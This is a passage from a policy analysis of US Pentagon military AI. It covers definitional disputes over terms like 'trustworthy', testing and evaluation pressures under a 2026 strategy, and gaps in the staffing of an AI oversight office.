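Another article in War on the Rocks describes a similar split over the meaning of "trustworthy". If technical experts define the word, the Pentagon will probably spend on security against threats such as poisoned data and on formal checks of the software. If operators define it, a tool is trustworthy when service members are willing to use it, and the money goes to better interfaces. Using only the operators' definition is risky because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

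Two earlier papers had made similar proposals. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) were not enough to guide development, purchasing and operations. It recommended borrowing definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the National Defense University, called for a common lexicon for the US military, its allies and the companies that supply them.

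A worldwide lexicon would be much harder to achieve, partly because some disagreements about words are disagreements about policy. A government that wants to keep a weapon has reason to prefer a definition that excludes it. Parallel glossaries are easier, and the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that experts in the unofficial US–Chinese talks planned them so that each side would know precisely what the other meant. That would be enough to prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis. But two offices that have to accept each other's test results need shared definitions, because they have to be measuring the same thing.

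### Testing and oversight under the 2026 strategy

No confirmed Defense One op-ed is about test and evaluation itself. In War on the Rocks in September 2025, the most experienced advocates of testing, the Pentagon's last two directors of operational test and evaluation, warned about the risks of fielding software-defined systems without rigorous testing. They had overseen trials of weapons under realistic conditions. Hegseth had ordered deep staff cuts at their old office that May. Their former role might incline them to defend the office, though they had also worked in the defence industry, which often complains about testing. Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, had expressed a similar view in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, saying that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other advanced software that needs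 continuous updates.

Part of the difficulty is technical. Developers usually evaluate AI with benchmarks, which pair a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out that neither Silicon Valley nor the Pentagon has a good answer to whether a system works in the real world. An enemy that disguises its tanks widens the gap between benchmark and battlefield performance.

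The 2026 strategy puts pressure on testing in two ways. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't set by law, and it requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, as War on the Rocks reports. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than law, so the board may be able to waive testing rules that appear only there.

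A 30-day deadline is much easier to defend for office software than for weapons. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. They would have to run 100 trials a day to finish in a month. A laboratory can put 3,000 questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, though checking the answers takes longer. Flying an armed drone against realistic targets 100 times a day is much harder, and testers may have to start again after a software update. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use.

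The Pentagon has sometimes moved more slowly than its strategy calls for. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 31 August that the department had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. This is some reassurance for people who feared the department would skip checks altogether. But security testing mainly checks whether a system protects data and keeps intruders out, and a secure chatbot can still give a planner a wrong answer.

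The evidence on oversight is worse. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the finding in October. The same audit found that nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished and that its main coordinating council had gone months without meeting, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The vacancies support the people who worry about haste, because three officials can't follow AI projects across the whole department. They don't prove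 that any particular system is unsafe, since the armed services also run tests. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's main AI office has been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. In a press release reposted by Soldier Systems, Cameron Stanley said that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

Congress has considered both loosening and tightening oversight of military AI. Lawfare's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned that the annual defence bill would roll back tests of whether contractors' promises are technically feasible and disclosures that help the Pentagon understand what it is paying for. Supporters, including much of the defence industry, said the changes would improve efficiency and encourage innovation. Both armed services committees also included AI oversight in their versions of the fiscal 2026 bill. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and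 a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes provisions for governance frameworks and for cross-department teams to manage and assess AI models. Those teams would have less information to work with if contractors no longer had to supply test results and cost data.
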